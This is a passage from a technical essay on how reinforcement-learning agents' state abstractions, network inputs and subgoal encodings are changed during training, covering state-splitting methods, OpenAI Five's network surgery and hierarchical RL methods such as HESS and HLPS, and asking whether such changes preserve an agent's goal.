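Guan and colleagues use a soft update, in which the children only partly inherit the parent's values. Their rule for merging states weights the average of the old values by 1 − ρ and a separately learned estimate by ρ. If a split used the same kind of blend, and the estimate for left in s1 had already reached 10, the new value would be 3 + 7ρ. Any ρ above 1/7 would make the agent go left in s1 immediately.

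If both agents were tested immediately after this split, the one that copied its values would show no change and the one that blended them would show a reversal, although both are maximising the same reward. Anyone running the test therefore needs to know how the new values were set.

### Results on navigation and control tasks

Dadvar and colleagues compared their method with six others on four tasks, with ten runs each. In a 36 × 36 office where the agent had to deliver coffee and mail, their method reached nearly 100% success in about 2,000 episodes. PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, reached about 80% in 2,500 episodes. In a 64 × 64 grid with pits, their method reached 100% within 4,000 episodes, while every other method stayed below 20%. In a 30 × 30 taxi task, it was close to 100% within 12,000 episodes, while ordinary Q-learning was at about 75% after 20,000. In a continuous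 task where the agent had to touch a green ball and avoid a red one, it did only slightly better than PPO.

Nayyar and colleagues ran PEARL 50 times on each of four tasks: office delivery, steering a ball past obstacles, carrying a package between cities, and scoring a goal in robot soccer. It outperformed MP-DQN and HyAR, two deep learning methods for parameterised actions, on all four. MP-DQN failed on every task and HyAR learned only the soccer task. Nayyar and colleagues had replaced the hand-designed starting weights in both methods' original code so that no method had a head start.

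Guan and colleagues tested their agent on 40 random 16 × 16 grids, a 128 × 128 map of Martian terrain, and Mountain Car, a standard control problem. Their agent outperformed a later version of the 2022 method, which was unstable on Mountain Car. An actor-critic agent with no abstraction learned faster at first on the small grids, because the tree agent needed episodes to build its abstraction. The actor-critic agent struggled on the larger map and on Mountain Car.

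The size penalty also affected which route the agent took. In a 16 × 16 maze with two narrow shortcuts, the agent with λ = 10 used 34 abstract states for 256 cells and ignored the shortcuts. With λ = 5, it used 55 states and took the shortcuts. Both agents had the same destination, and the routes differed because the first agent had a coarser map, though an observer might mistake its route for a dislike of narrow corridors.

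All three groups measured success rates or returns. High success at the end of training shows that the agent reached the designers' goal after many splits, which is good evidence that the reward kept it pursuing that goal. But the published curves average over many episodes and runs, so they cannot show whether any single split changed the agent's target or its skill.

### What each kind of abstraction guarantees

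Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) sorted abstractions into five classes by what the merged states have in common. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) restates the classes and the main results. The last column of the table below follows from the definitions.

| Class | What merged states share | Is the best abstract policy optimal in the real task? | Does Q-learning find an optimal policy? | Does the condition survive further splitting? |
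|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-irrelevance | Rewards, and chances of reaching each abstract state | Yes | Yes | Not always |
| Qπ-irrelevance | Q-values under every policy | Yes | Yes | Depends on which policies count |
| Q\*-irrelevance | Optimal Q-values | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| a\*-irrelevance | An optimal action and its value | Yes | Yes, although the values may not converge | Yes |
| π\*-irrelevance | An optimal action | Not always | Not always | Yes |

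π\*-irrelevance can fail even though it merges only states where the same action is best. For example, suppose a fork leads to room A on the left and room B on the right. Pressing a button is the best action in both rooms, but it gives a reward of 10 in A and 1 in B. Taking the passage to B also gives a reward of 0.1. If the abstraction merges the rooms, both passages lead to the same abstract state, so the agent goes right for the extra 0.1 and misses the reward of 10. The other four classes would keep the rooms separate because the rooms have different values.

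If the agent later splits A from B, it will start going left at the fork, even though the fork itself never split. Testing an agent only in the new states is therefore not enough to show how a refinement changed its behaviour.

Nearly all of these guarantees depend on one reward function, so a new reward can invalidate the last four classes completely. But Congeduti and Oliehoek define model-irrelevance, the bisimulation condition from the hallway, with separate requirements for transitions and rewards. If the designers change the reward, the transition requirement still holds, and they only have to check that merged states have the same rewards under the new function. Grouping the hallway by row therefore works for any reward that depends only on the row.

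The splitting methods divide states based on differences in value and aren't designed for this kind of independence. Dadvar and colleagues describe their abstractions as "reward-function specific".

### Which guarantees survive another split

Q\*-, a\*- and π\*-irrelevance compare merged states directly with each other. If one of these conditions holds before a split, it still holds afterwards, because every pair of states that stays merged already met it.

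Splitting an abstract state can break model-irrelevance, because the condition depends on which abstract states each action leads to. In the dry hallway, grouping cells by row satisfies the condition. Suppose an algorithm needlessly separates the west cell of row 3 from the other two. A step north from row 2 then leads to different abstract states depending on the column, as it did with the puddle, so the cells of row 2 no longer meet the condition for merging.

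This does not harm the original task. The optimal Q-values in row 2 are the same as before, so the new grouping still satisfies Q\*-irrelevance, and Q-learning can still find the best policy. However, the designers lose their exact model of the transitions between abstract states.

Qπ-irrelevance still holds after a split if "every policy" means all policies over the underlying states, because the condition then compares pairs of states directly. It can fail if the phrase covers only policies that act alike in merged states, because a split allows new policies. For example, a new policy could go north from the west cell of row 3 and south from the other two cells in that row, which would give the merged cells of row 2 different Q-values.

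Splitting a state never removes a policy the agent already had. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a finer abstraction can express every policy a coarser one can, and that its best policy is at least as good. For example, after s1 and s2 separate, the agent can still go right in both. If an agent gets worse after a split, the cause is in its values or its learning, because the new representation still allows the old behaviour.

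### How much value a rough grouping can cost

Few real states have exactly equal Q-values, so useful abstractions have to merge states that are only similar. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, bound the cost. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the optimal Q-values of merged states differ by at most ε for every action. If the agent follows the best abstract policy, then from any state s

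V\*(s) − V(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²,

where V\* is the optimal value and V is the value the agent gets. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 2 × 0.01 / 0.01 = 2. The highest possible value is 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, so the agent could lose up to a fifth of it.

The bound stops being useful once ε reaches (1 − γ)/2, because it is then at least as large as the greatest possible loss. That threshold is 0.05 for γ = 0.9, but only 0.0005 for γ = 0.999, the discount factor in the taxi task, where values could be as high as 1,000. For s1 and s2, ε is 1 after dividing all payments by 10. The game lasts one step, so γ is effectively 0 and the bound is 2, although no policy can lose more than 1. The actual loss in s1 is 0.6.

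Merging states because their rewards and transitions are similar gives an even weaker guarantee. The factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 for γ = 0.9, becomes (1 + γ(|S| − 1))/(1 − γ)³, where |S| is the number of underlying states. For the hallway's fifteen cells and the same γ, that is 13,600. Small errors in the transition probabilities can add up over many states and steps.

Guan and colleagues separate two sources of error in the abstract agent's value estimates: using a single value for states that are worth different amounts, and forcing those states to share an action. In the s1 and s2 example, the agent earns 5.8 if it chooses an action for each state separately and 4 if the states must share one, a loss of 1.8. This loss depends on the actions and cannot be detected from state values alone, so Guan and colleagues use Q-estimates to guide the splitting.

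These bounds use optimal values, so they don't directly cover agents that are still learning, whose splitting algorithms have only their current estimates. Guan and colleagues consider one split at a time and leave guarantees for the whole tree to future work.

A small loss of value also doesn't guarantee that the agent kept its target. If one exit gives a reward of 1 and another gives 0.99, a change in representation could switch the agent from the first exit to the second and reduce the value by about 0.01. This would be nearly perfect behaviour according to the bound.

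### A new goal with the old map

Guan and colleagues also changed the goal while keeping the abstraction. After their agent had learned to reach the top-left corner of a grid, they moved the goal to the bottom-right corner and reset the actor and critic, but kept the squares the agent had learned. The agent reached the new goal reliably after much less training than one that started from scratch. It added detail near the new goal and merged squares elsewhere.

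Some areas near the old goal stayed finely divided, which Guan and colleagues attribute to the agent not trying enough alternative actions there. The values that had drawn the agent to the old corner were gone, and it was now heading to the opposite side of the grid because of the new reward. A researcher who examined only the agent's map might mistake the extra detail for a sign that it still valued the old corner.

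## OpenAI Five: adding observations to a network in the middle of training

A state-splitting algorithm keeps its values in a table, so anyone can look up which values the new states inherited after a split. A neural network's policy instead depends on millions of weights, and adding an input requires new weights, which need starting values. OpenAI faced this problem about once every two weeks between June 2018 and April 2019 while training OpenAI Five, an agent that played the video game Dota 2.

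In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's main building. A game takes about 45 minutes, and a team can see only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes the agent as five copies of one network, each controlling one hero. At every step the network received about 16,000 numbers, such as the position and health of each visible unit. It passed them through an LSTM, a layer whose internal state carries over from one step to the next, giving it a memory. The agent learned by playing against itself, with older versions as opponents in 20% of its games. On April 13, 2019, it beat the reigning world champions, OG, two games to none.

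The agent's inputs kept changing because OpenAI's engineers were experimenting with the network, adding parts of the game they had left out at first, and keeping up with new versions from the game's publisher, Valve. Training from scratch after each change would have taken too long; OpenAI moved the agent to one new version only eight days before the OG match, for example. So the engineers edited the trained network to fit the new inputs, aiming to keep it playing as well as before, and continued training. They called this surgery. More than twenty surgeries succeeded, and many others failed.

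| Date | Change | Parameters afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| June 30, 2018 | Start of training | 43,436,520 |
| August 18, 2018 | Removal of "cheating" observations | 43,805,274 |
| August 26, 2018 | LSTM of twice the size | 156,737,674 |
| October 3, 2018 | Timing of the next appearance of Roshan, a powerful monster | 156,809,501 |
| October 24, 2018 | Timers for the next neutral creatures and power-ups | 156,286,867 |
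| November 28, 2018 | A new item, Divine Rapier, and better information on enemy heroes that are out of sight | 156,221,669 |
| December 14, 2018 | Line-of-sight information, each hero's next purchase, and control of the Buyback action | 157,650,795 |
| April 5, 2019 | Dota 2 version 7.21 | 158,502,815 |

Some of these changes were tiny. The Roshan surgery added 16 parameters to a network of more than 156 million. Some new inputs may not have refined the state representation. If creatures appear on a fixed schedule and the network already receives the game clock, a timer is redundant, like the hallway robot's second compass. Removing the "cheating" observations, presumably facts that human players could not see, made the representation coarser.

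### The same action in every game state

Berner and colleagues treat the agent as two functions. An encoder E, which in this case is ordinary code, turns a game state s into an array of numbers. The policy π turns that array into a probability for each action. A new observation replaces E with a larger encoder Ê, whose output is a longer array that the old policy cannot accept. The new policy π̂ can't be the same function as π, but it can still behave identically in the game:

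π̂(Ê(s)) = π(E(s)) for every game state s.

Suppose the old array x enters the network through a weight matrix W, so that the next layer receives Wx. The engineers append the new observations to x and add columns of zeros to W. The next layer then receives

[W 0][x; x_new] = Wx + 0·x_new = Wx.

Every later layer gets the same inputs as before, so the action probabilities don't change. The value estimates don't change either, because they come from the same LSTM.

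*Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) had introduced such function-preserving changes for image classifiers. It widened a layer by copying some of its units and dividing the outgoing weights among the copies. It added a layer by starting it as the identity function, which passes its input through unchanged. OpenAI extended the idea to new observations.

Suppose an agent has two inputs, its own health x₁ and its enemy's health x₂. It attacks whenever y = 2x₁ − x₂ is above 1.2. With x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.5, y is 1.1, so the agent holds back. Engineers then add a third input, x₃, the share of nearby ground in the agent's line of sight, and give it a weight of 0. The weights change from (2, −1) to (2, −1, 0), so y is still 1.1 whatever the value of x₃.

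Like copying old values into both halves of a split state, this leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged at first. The old and new networks give the same output for every possible input, so an observer who infers a goal from the agent's behaviour would infer the same goal just before and just after the change, even from out-of-distribution situations. De Blanc's translated utility function has no comparable guarantee.

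### After the first update

The equality lasts only until training resumes. Suppose the agent is in the state (0.8, 0.5, 0.6) and the training algorithm raises y there by changing each weight in proportion to its input. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 2.08, −0.95 and 0.06, and y rises to 1.225, so the agent attacks. After this one update, the agent's choice depends on the new input, because if x₃ were 0 and the other inputs were the same, y would be only 1.189 and the agent would still hold back.

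*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) gives the general rule that the gradient for the new weights is the error signal at the next layer multiplied by the new inputs, so the weights can start learning immediately, even from zero. OpenAI Five's learning rate was never above 0.00005, and each update averaged over about one to three million time steps, so its weights changed much more gradually than those in the example.

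The new dependence is useful if it helps the agent reach its old target, but it could also change the target. If a new input accompanies success throughout training, like the red of the doors in Hubinger and colleagues' mazes, its weights may grow until the agent pursues whatever raises that input. Exact surgery doesn't prevent this, because the target would change during the training that follows.

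*Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth* (Unlu, 2026) shows that networks that compute the same function at the start can perform differently after further training. Unlu doubled the width of a small language model in several ways. One method copied every unit, and another placed the old model in half of the new network and left the other half inactive. Both preserved the original function. The copied network learned better over 16 training steps, and also over 128 steps with shuffled data and random noise. The half-inactive network did better over 128 steps with fixed data and no noise. Unlu measured prediction error in a model of about 8.5 million parameters, so the experiment doesn't show that goals diverge.

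### Changes that could not be exact

To widen an ordinary hidden layer, OpenAI gave the new units random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights. The zero weights kept the new units from affecting the next layer at first, and the random weights made them different enough for training to develop each one separately.

This didn't work when the engineers increased the LSTM from 2,048 units to 4,096, because its units feed back into one another at the next step. Ordinary random weights would have disturbed the agent's play, while zero weights would have made the new units identical, and training could never have made them differ. The engineers used small random weights, choosing the largest scale that did not noticeably lower the agent's TrueSkill, a rating based on wins and losses. They checked only skill, so they could have missed a change in what the agent was aiming for if it still won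 as often.

Removing inputs was also difficult. If a policy relies on an observation, removing it forces the agent to act the same way in states it used to treat differently, so no setting of the remaining weights can guarantee the same behaviour. OpenAI removed some obsolete observations, but the engineers often kept the input and set it to a constant. One observation entered the network twice, first as a plain number and later in a better format, because the surgery tools could not delete the first version.

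Restarting training after surgery caused a further problem. OpenAI used Adam, an optimisation algorithm that scales each weight's updates using running averages of past gradients, and these averages no longer fitted the network. The engineers set the learning rate to zero for the first several hours, which kept the weights fixed while the averages adjusted and the mix of training games settled. This would have been a convenient time to test the agent's goal, because the agent was still the one that surgery had produced.

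OpenAI also had to perform every surgery on the older versions that served as opponents. An opponent that played worse after a faulty surgery would never recover, because OpenAI no longer trained it.

The Buyback action, which lets a player pay gold to revive a dead hero immediately, required a different approach. A hand-written script controlled it until December 2018. When OpenAI first let the network control it in every game, the network made worse decisions than the script. The agent adapted its whole strategy to games in which both teams misused Buyback, and its overall skill dropped significantly. OpenAI then slowly raised the share of training games in which the network controlled Buyback from 0% to 100%. If TrueSkill fell, the engineers reversed the change and tried again more slowly.

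A drop of this kind doesn't imply that the agent's goal changed. Strategies that win when everyone uses Buyback well may differ from those that win when everyone wastes it, so the agent could have been trying to win throughout while learning to play games in which everyone wasted it.

### Matching old weights to new inputs

Deciding by hand which weights to copy was slow and error-prone. Raiman, Zhang and Dennison (2019), in *Neural Network Surgery with Sets*, automated this step with a named list of inputs for each version of the network. Their method finds which weights each input affects, then compares the old and new versions to determine which weights to copy, move or initialise afresh.

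One way to find the affected weights is to set a single input to 1 and all others to 0, so that in the first layer only the weights attached to that input receive a gradient. A faster way is to run a copy of the network that tracks inputs with true-or-false flags instead of doing arithmetic. Wherever the original network would combine an input with a weight, the copy flags that weight for that input.

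Raiman and colleagues tested both methods by adding 12 features per hero to the network that had played OG. Each method found every connection and transferred 98.68% of the parameters. The flag method took about 38 seconds and the gradient method about 908 seconds. The gradient method needed positive starting weights and some changes to the network's operations to avoid missing connections.

This method matches inputs by name, whereas de Blanc's map matched states by their behaviour alone. It can detect that "attack damage" has moved from the third input to the fifth, but not that a new version of the game has changed what attack damage does. The 98.68% also counts weights and does not directly measure goals. Raiman and colleagues leave the problem of continuing training without scrambling the transferred weights to future work.

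OpenAI's robotics team used another approach for a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's Cube. According to *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), the network converted each type of observation separately into 512 numbers and added the results, which made new observations easy to include. For larger changes, the team trained a new network to copy the old one's action probabilities and value estimates. The new network controlled the simulated hand during this training, so it learned to copy the old one in the situations it reached itself. This works for any change of architecture as long as the available actions stay the same, but the two networks agree only approximately, and only in the situations that come up during copying.

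### What winning reveals about the goal

OpenAI calculated a TrueSkill rating for each new version by having it play a pool of reference agents. A random player had a rating of 0, and an agent rated about 8.3 points above another won roughly 80% of their games. The ratings favoured newer agents, because all games used the latest rules and inputs, which older agents had not trained with.

A high rating is good evidence that OpenAI Five kept doing things that lead to victory, but it can't show whether the agent was aiming at victory itself or at something that usually comes with it. Training rewarded both. Winning earned 5 points, while destroying a barracks or gaining 1,000 gold earned 6, and losing a hero subtracted 1. All rewards except the one for winning shrank by 40% for every ten minutes of play.

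OpenAI made minor changes to the reward weights during the run. It also raised a setting called team spirit, τ, from 0.3 to 1. If a hero's own reward is ρ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄.

Suppose a hero can sacrifice itself, losing 1, so that a teammate gains 2. The team's average is (−1 + 2) / 5 = 0.2. With τ = 0.3, the hero receives 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 0.2 = −0.64, so the sacrifice is a mistake. With τ = 1 it receives 0.2, so the sacrifice is worthwhile. (This leaves out a further adjustment that subtracts the other team's average reward.)

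OpenAI also raised the discount factor, which it expressed as a time horizon, from 60 seconds to 840 seconds. A reward five minutes away counted for less than 1% of its full value at the start of training and about 70% at the end.

The designers wanted the agent to win throughout training, but the reward used to train it changed substantially. Berner and colleagues report that the agent at first sought large group fights and later learned to concentrate resources on its strongest heroes. Greater skill, new observations or the new reward settings might explain this shift. No test distinguished between these explanations, or between the agent's goal and its skill.

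OpenAI did find one change that made the agent win more often but would barely have shown up in a measure based on reward. Early in the project, the engineers had varied team spirit from game to game and given the network the current value as 128 learned numbers. They soon stopped varying it but could not easily remove the input, so those numbers stayed in the network as constants. A team member later replaced all 128 with zeros, and the edited agent won about 55% of its games against the original. Its average reward was about the same, which may be why training had not produced the improvement. Random changes to the same numbers always made the agent worse, and Berner and colleagues do not know why zeros helped.

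The project also studied the agent's plans with small added networks that read the LSTM's state and predicted whether each hero would soon help to destroy a particular building. In the first game against OG, the predictions for two heroes rose as the heroes attacked a tower and fell when enemies chased them away. Comparing such predictions before and after the LSTM doubled in size could have shown whether the agent's plans changed along with its memory, but OpenAI used the networks mainly to analyse the OG match.

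### Training again without surgery

After the OG match, OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final inputs, network and game rules, so it needed no surgery. Between May 18 and July 12, 2019, Rerun used about 150 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 770 for OpenAI Five by the time it played OG. (One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second.) Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving when OpenAI stopped training it.

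Surgery still saved time during development. If OpenAI had spent two months retraining after each of twenty major changes, the project would have taken 40 months instead of 10. But Berner and colleagues acknowledge that the agent with surgeries levelled off below the one trained from scratch.

The comparison can't show how much of that gap surgery caused. Rerun followed a simpler training schedule based on lessons from the first run. Its team spirit rose only to 0.8 and its horizon only to 360 seconds, so the two agents did not train on the same final reward. OpenAI Five may also have kept habits from earlier versions of the game, or become slower to learn after months of training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (2023) tries to restore an agent's ability to learn by adding parameters that leave its predictions unchanged at first. All of these explanations are consistent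 with the agent having kept its goal.

The order of the changes also mattered. Divine Rapier is a powerful item that a hero drops on death, so enemies can pick it up. When Rerun could buy it from the start, the agent's reward and skill fell, and banning the item let the agent improve again. OpenAI Five did not have this problem. Berner and colleagues suggest that this was because it first encountered the item after team spirit had reached 1. They think that with lower team spirit, the item may have made rewards too variable for the agent to learn reliable values.

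### Function-preserving growth in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use these techniques in reinforcement learning, often to enlarge a network rather than to add inputs. In *Growing with Experience*, Fehring, Lindauer and Eimer (2025) added identity layers to agents' networks during training. In a room-navigation game, this raised success rates from 6% to as much as 54% for deep networks. On a simulated four-legged robot, agents with fixed networks learned only to stay alive, while agents with growing networks learned to walk forward. The agents' inputs and rewards stayed the same, and the researchers measured only success and reward.

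Preserving the function isn't always necessary for good performance. *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) enlarges an agent's critic with random weights and finds that no special initialization is needed. Further training on the reward can correct any value estimates that the new weights disrupt.

The closest recent parallel to OpenAI's method is Bora's simulated humanoid robot. Bora enlarged its input from 253 numbers to 274 so that it could follow reference movements for its legs. With the new weights set to zero, the robot's actions matched the old ones to within 0.00001. But at another restart in the same run, the training program lost its record of the task difficulty, so the speed range fell from 1.7 metres per second to 1.0 and the terrain became easier. The reward formula was the same, but the robot now trained on different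 situations, which unintentionally changed its training objective. Bora recommends saving the task difficulty together with the network. The evidence comes from a single training run in simulation.

In *SHOES*, Tsuruhara, Chen and Kawaharazuka (2026) deliberately changed the reward. They fitted shoes to a four-legged robot, froze its walking policy and added small trainable modules. The original reward had covered several aspects of walking, but the new one covered only how well the robot followed speed commands. The modules initially had no effect, so the robot's first action with them was exactly the old policy's, even though the reward had changed. In simulation, flat shoes reduced the robot's speed in the commanded direction to 67.0% of its barefoot level, and training restored it to 93.5%. With four other kinds of footwear, the fall rate dropped from 55.4% to 6.3%, although the new reward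 had no term for stability.

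## Subgoals written in a representation that is still being learned

For OpenAI Five and the walking robots, code outside the agent computed the reward, so editing the network could not alter it. Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits the agent into two policies, and only the high-level policy keeps this protection. It is trained on the environment's reward and picks a subgoal every few dozen steps. The low-level policy chooses movements to reach that subgoal, and its reward comes from a formula inside the agent that compares the agent's current state with the subgoal.

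In early systems, designers chose how to represent subgoals, for example as pairs of map coordinates. Many later systems learn the representation. An encoder φ maps each state s to a code φ(s), and a subgoal g is a point in the same space. The low-level policy's reward is −‖φ(s) − g‖, the negative distance between the current code and the subgoal. Because the encoder trains alongside both the high-level and low-level policies, the same point can refer to different states at different times.

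### A subgoal that moves from position 6 to position 4

Suppose a robot starts at position 0 in a straight corridor with an exit at position 6. The encoder is φ(x) = x, and the high level has learned to issue the subgoal 6. An update then changes the encoder to φ(x) = 1.5x.

| | φ(x) = x | φ(x) = 1.5x |
|---|---|---|
| Position that subgoal 6 refers to | 6 | 4 |
| Low-level reward at position 4 | −2 | 0 |
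| Low-level reward at position 6 | 0 | −3 |
| Subgoal that refers to the exit | 6 | 9 |

The robot's behavior immediately after the update depends on the low level's inputs. If the low level has learned to move right while x is below g, the robot still stops at the exit, although the low level's reward there is now −3. Further training then teaches it to stop at position 4. If it has learned to move right while φ(x) is below g, the robot stops at position 4 straight away. The success rate at the exit would then fall to zero, even though the low level has lost no skill and still matches its code to the subgoal perfectly.

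The update also makes stored experience out of date. These agents usually keep a replay buffer of past steps that they reuse for training. In one high-level record, the robot might have issued subgoal 6 from position 0 and earned the exit reward. After the update, issuing 6 no longer has that result. The algorithm can recompute low-level rewards with the new encoder, but the high-level record needs a different subgoal. Hindsight relabelling replaces the stored subgoal with the current code of a state the robot actually reached. In this example that state is the exit, and its code is now 9.

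*S3* (2026) argues that relabelling treats only the symptoms of instability between the two levels. It instead favours subgoals whose outcomes the agent can predict with confidence. *S3* mainly addresses two policies changing at the same time, but an encoder update would presumably also make outcomes harder to predict.

The environment's reward eventually corrects the high level, because the exit still gives the same reward but issuing 6 no longer leads to it. If the value of issuing 6 starts at 1 and each failure lowers it by a tenth of its current value, it drops below an alternative valued at 0.5 after seven failures. The high level can then learn that issuing 9 leads to the exit. The environment's reward doesn't correct the low level, which is trained on its own reward formula, and that formula now favours position 4. The agent keeps heading for the exit only because the high level relearns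 which subgoals lead there, and it may have to do so after every large change to the encoder.

### Anchoring new codes to old ones

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Active Hierarchical Exploration with Stable Subgoal Representation Learning*, tried to prevent unnecessary changes. Their method, HESS, trains the encoder on triplets of states from the same path, using the loss

‖φ(sₜ) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖ + max(0, δ − ‖φ(sₜ) − φ(sₜ₊c)‖).

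This loss pulls the codes of neighbouring states together and pushes the codes of states that are c steps apart to a distance of at least δ. Suppose the robot moves one position per step, c is 4 and δ is 6. For an encoder φ(x) = kx, the loss is k + max(0, 6 − 4k). It equals 3 for k = 1 and reaches its minimum of 1.5 at k = 1.5, so the stretch in the example is an improvement by this standard.

Other changes to the encoder do not improve the loss. The loss depends only on distances between codes, so the encoders 1.5x, 1.5x + 3 and −1.5x all have the same loss. But subgoal 6 refers to position 4 under the first encoder, position 2 under the second and position −4 under the third. Random variation in training could move the encoder among such equivalents indefinitely.

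HESS adds a penalty, λ(s)‖φ(s) − φ_old(s)‖, for moving a state's code away from its value before the update. The algorithm ranks the stored triplets by their loss and sets λ to 0.1 for the first state in each of the best-fitting 30%. λ is zero for all other states, so codes that fit badly can change freely.

In the corridor, adding 3 to every code would add a penalty of 0.3 at each anchored state without reducing the triplet loss. Stretching the code from x to 1.5x would also add a penalty of 0.3 at position 6 if that state were anchored, but it would reduce the triplet loss by 1.5. The anchor therefore discourages drift that doesn't improve the encoder, while still allowing subgoal 6 to move when the improvement outweighs the penalty. Small changes can also add up over many updates, because φ_old is the encoder just before the current update, not the original one.

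HESS updates its encoder only once every 100 episodes. In the tasks with 500-step episodes, the high level chooses a subgoal every 50 steps, so it makes about 1,000 choices under each version of the encoder.

Drift also interferes with exploration. HESS divides the subgoal space into cells, counts visits to each, and looks for subgoals in rarely visited areas. In the corridor, the cell for codes 6 to 9 first covers positions 6 to 9 and then positions 4 to 6, so the old counts apply to the wrong positions. Li and colleagues observed this kind of mismatch in a maze after 200,000 steps. They therefore combined the counts with a measure of "potential", which estimates how close the robot can get to a point slightly beyond each subgoal.

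The HESS experiments used simulated robots that had to cross mazes, push a block aside, stride over a hurdle or climb a hill. The only reward was 1 for reaching a distant target. Over five runs per task, HESS outperformed all five comparison methods, including non-hierarchical training and LESSON, an earlier method that learns subgoal codes with the same triplet loss but no anchor. Removing the anchor lowered performance most when the robot saw the maze through low-resolution images, and less with ordinary numerical inputs. Removing the potential measure greatly lowered success rates, so stable codes cannot account for all of HESS's advantage.

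More direct evidence comes from plots of the codes along five paths through an image-based maze. Without the anchor, the best first subgoal in these plots was above the start after 250,000 steps and to its right after 650,000. The maze and the exit were the same, so only the encoding had changed. With the anchor, codes near the start barely changed from 250,000 steps onward.

### Smoothing the code with a Gaussian process

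Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Subgoal Representations for Hierarchical Reinforcement learning*, replaced the single encoder with a probability distribution over possible encoders. Their method, HLPS, treats a neural network's output as a noisy measurement of the true code. It then applies a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar states are expected to have similar codes. The smoothed codes are

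Z = C(C + σ²I)⁻¹F,

where F contains the network's raw codes, C the similarity of each pair of states, σ² the noise variance, and I is the identity matrix.

Suppose two nearby states have a similarity of 0.8, each has a similarity of 1 with itself, and σ² is 0.5. If the raw code of the first state jumps by 3 and the other doesn't change, the smoothed codes move by about 1.6 and 0.7. If both raw codes jump by 3, both smoothed codes move by about 2.3. The smoothing dampens an isolated jump much more than a shift that neighbouring states share, so if the whole corridor were stretched, most of that change would remain after smoothing.

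During an episode, HLPS updates its estimate with every state the robot passes through. This lets the code retain information about earlier steps, but the code for one position can then depend on the route the robot took to get there.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot, adding random noise to its position at every step. The table gives success rates after 10 million steps, averaged over ten runs, with a reward only for reaching the target. HRAC, an earlier method, uses hand-chosen subgoal coordinates and restricts the high level to nearby subgoals.

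| Task | HLPS | HESS | LESSON | HRAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross a U-shaped maze | 93% | 84% | 77% | 83% |
| Push a block out of the way | 91% | 77% | 71% | 8% |
| Push a block into a chasm and cross it | 79% | 29% | 54% | 24% |
| Cross four rooms | 89% | 82% | 77% | 76% |

HESS did worse than LESSON on the chasm task, despite its anchor. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its visit counts, which mixed old and new codes and sent the robot after unreachable subgoals. Li and colleagues had used fixed starting points and targets, whereas these tasks varied both during training. In plots from the chasm task, HLPS's codes hardly changed after 5 million steps, while those of HESS and LESSON kept shifting. Neither group measured the drift directly by reporting how far a stored subgoal moved in the real maze when the encoder changed.

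In another experiment, the researchers copied the encoder and the low-level policy from the chasm task to the block-pushing task and trained a new high-level policy from scratch. The robot learned faster and reached a higher success rate than one with no transferred parts. Because they copied both together, each subgoal initially kept its old meaning for the low-level policy, and the new high-level policy had to learn only which subgoals to use.

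### A stable code can still be a poor one

A hand-chosen code, such as the robot's x and y coordinates, never drifts. Wang and colleagues tried this in versions of the tasks without noise. The robot solved the maze in 64% of trials and the chasm task in 28%, compared with 89% and 54% for LESSON, which learns its code without a constraint against drift, and 96% and 74% for HLPS. Besides being stable, a code needs distances that reflect the low level's progress. Two points on opposite sides of a wall have similar coordinates, but the robot may need a long detour to get from one to the other.

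Li and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they varied the time between encoder updates. Updating every 50 episodes slightly reduced performance because the code was less stable. Updating every 500 episodes left the robot with a poor code for so long that it rarely learned to solve the image-based maze. Anchoring too large a share of the states also slowed the encoder's learning.

A system can avoid some of this trade-off by storing the subgoal in fixed features and encoding it afresh whenever it computes a reward. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Spatial Information into Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Graph Representations*, use a reward of this kind:

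−‖φ(s) − g‖² + α E(φ(s)) · E(g).

Here φ(s) describes the state in the original features, g is a subgoal in the same features, and E is an encoder that keeps learning. The weight α determines how much the learned part of the reward counts. If the original feature is the robot's position, a subgoal of 6 still refers to position 6 when E changes. The learned part of the reward may change, but the algorithm encodes the state and the subgoal with the same version of E, so rotating all the codes, for example, does not change their dot product. If φ itself changes, the subgoal is no longer guaranteed to keep its meaning.

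The encoder learns from a graph of visited states, in which frequent moves between two states strengthen their connection. Zhang and colleagues update the encoder when enough of the graph has changed, instead of at regular intervals. Replacing one of the N states adds N − 1 to a counter, strengthening a connection adds 1, and an update follows once the counter passes β(N² − N). With β = 0.1, replacing slightly more than a tenth of the states triggers an update. The encoder therefore changes often while the robot discovers new places and rarely once the graph settles. This approach improved existing hierarchical methods in several simulated tasks, but its undirected graph suits environments where the robot can usually reverse its moves.

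### Regions that split when their members reach different places

A subgoal can also be a region of the state space, such as "between positions 4 and 8". *Goal Space Abstraction in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Reachability Analysis* (Zadem, Mover and Nguyen, 2023) introduced GARA, a method that learns such regions. GARA defines the regions' boundaries in the environment's own variables, so no encoder can move them. The boundaries change only when the algorithm splits a region.

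GARA aims for regions in which either every state leads to the target region or none does. In one of its example mazes, a robot that starts in the upper half of a region and goes right reaches the target, while one that starts in the lower half ends up elsewhere, so GARA separates the halves. It splits states by where the low-level policy can take the robot, rather than by differences in expected reward, as methods based on Q-values do.

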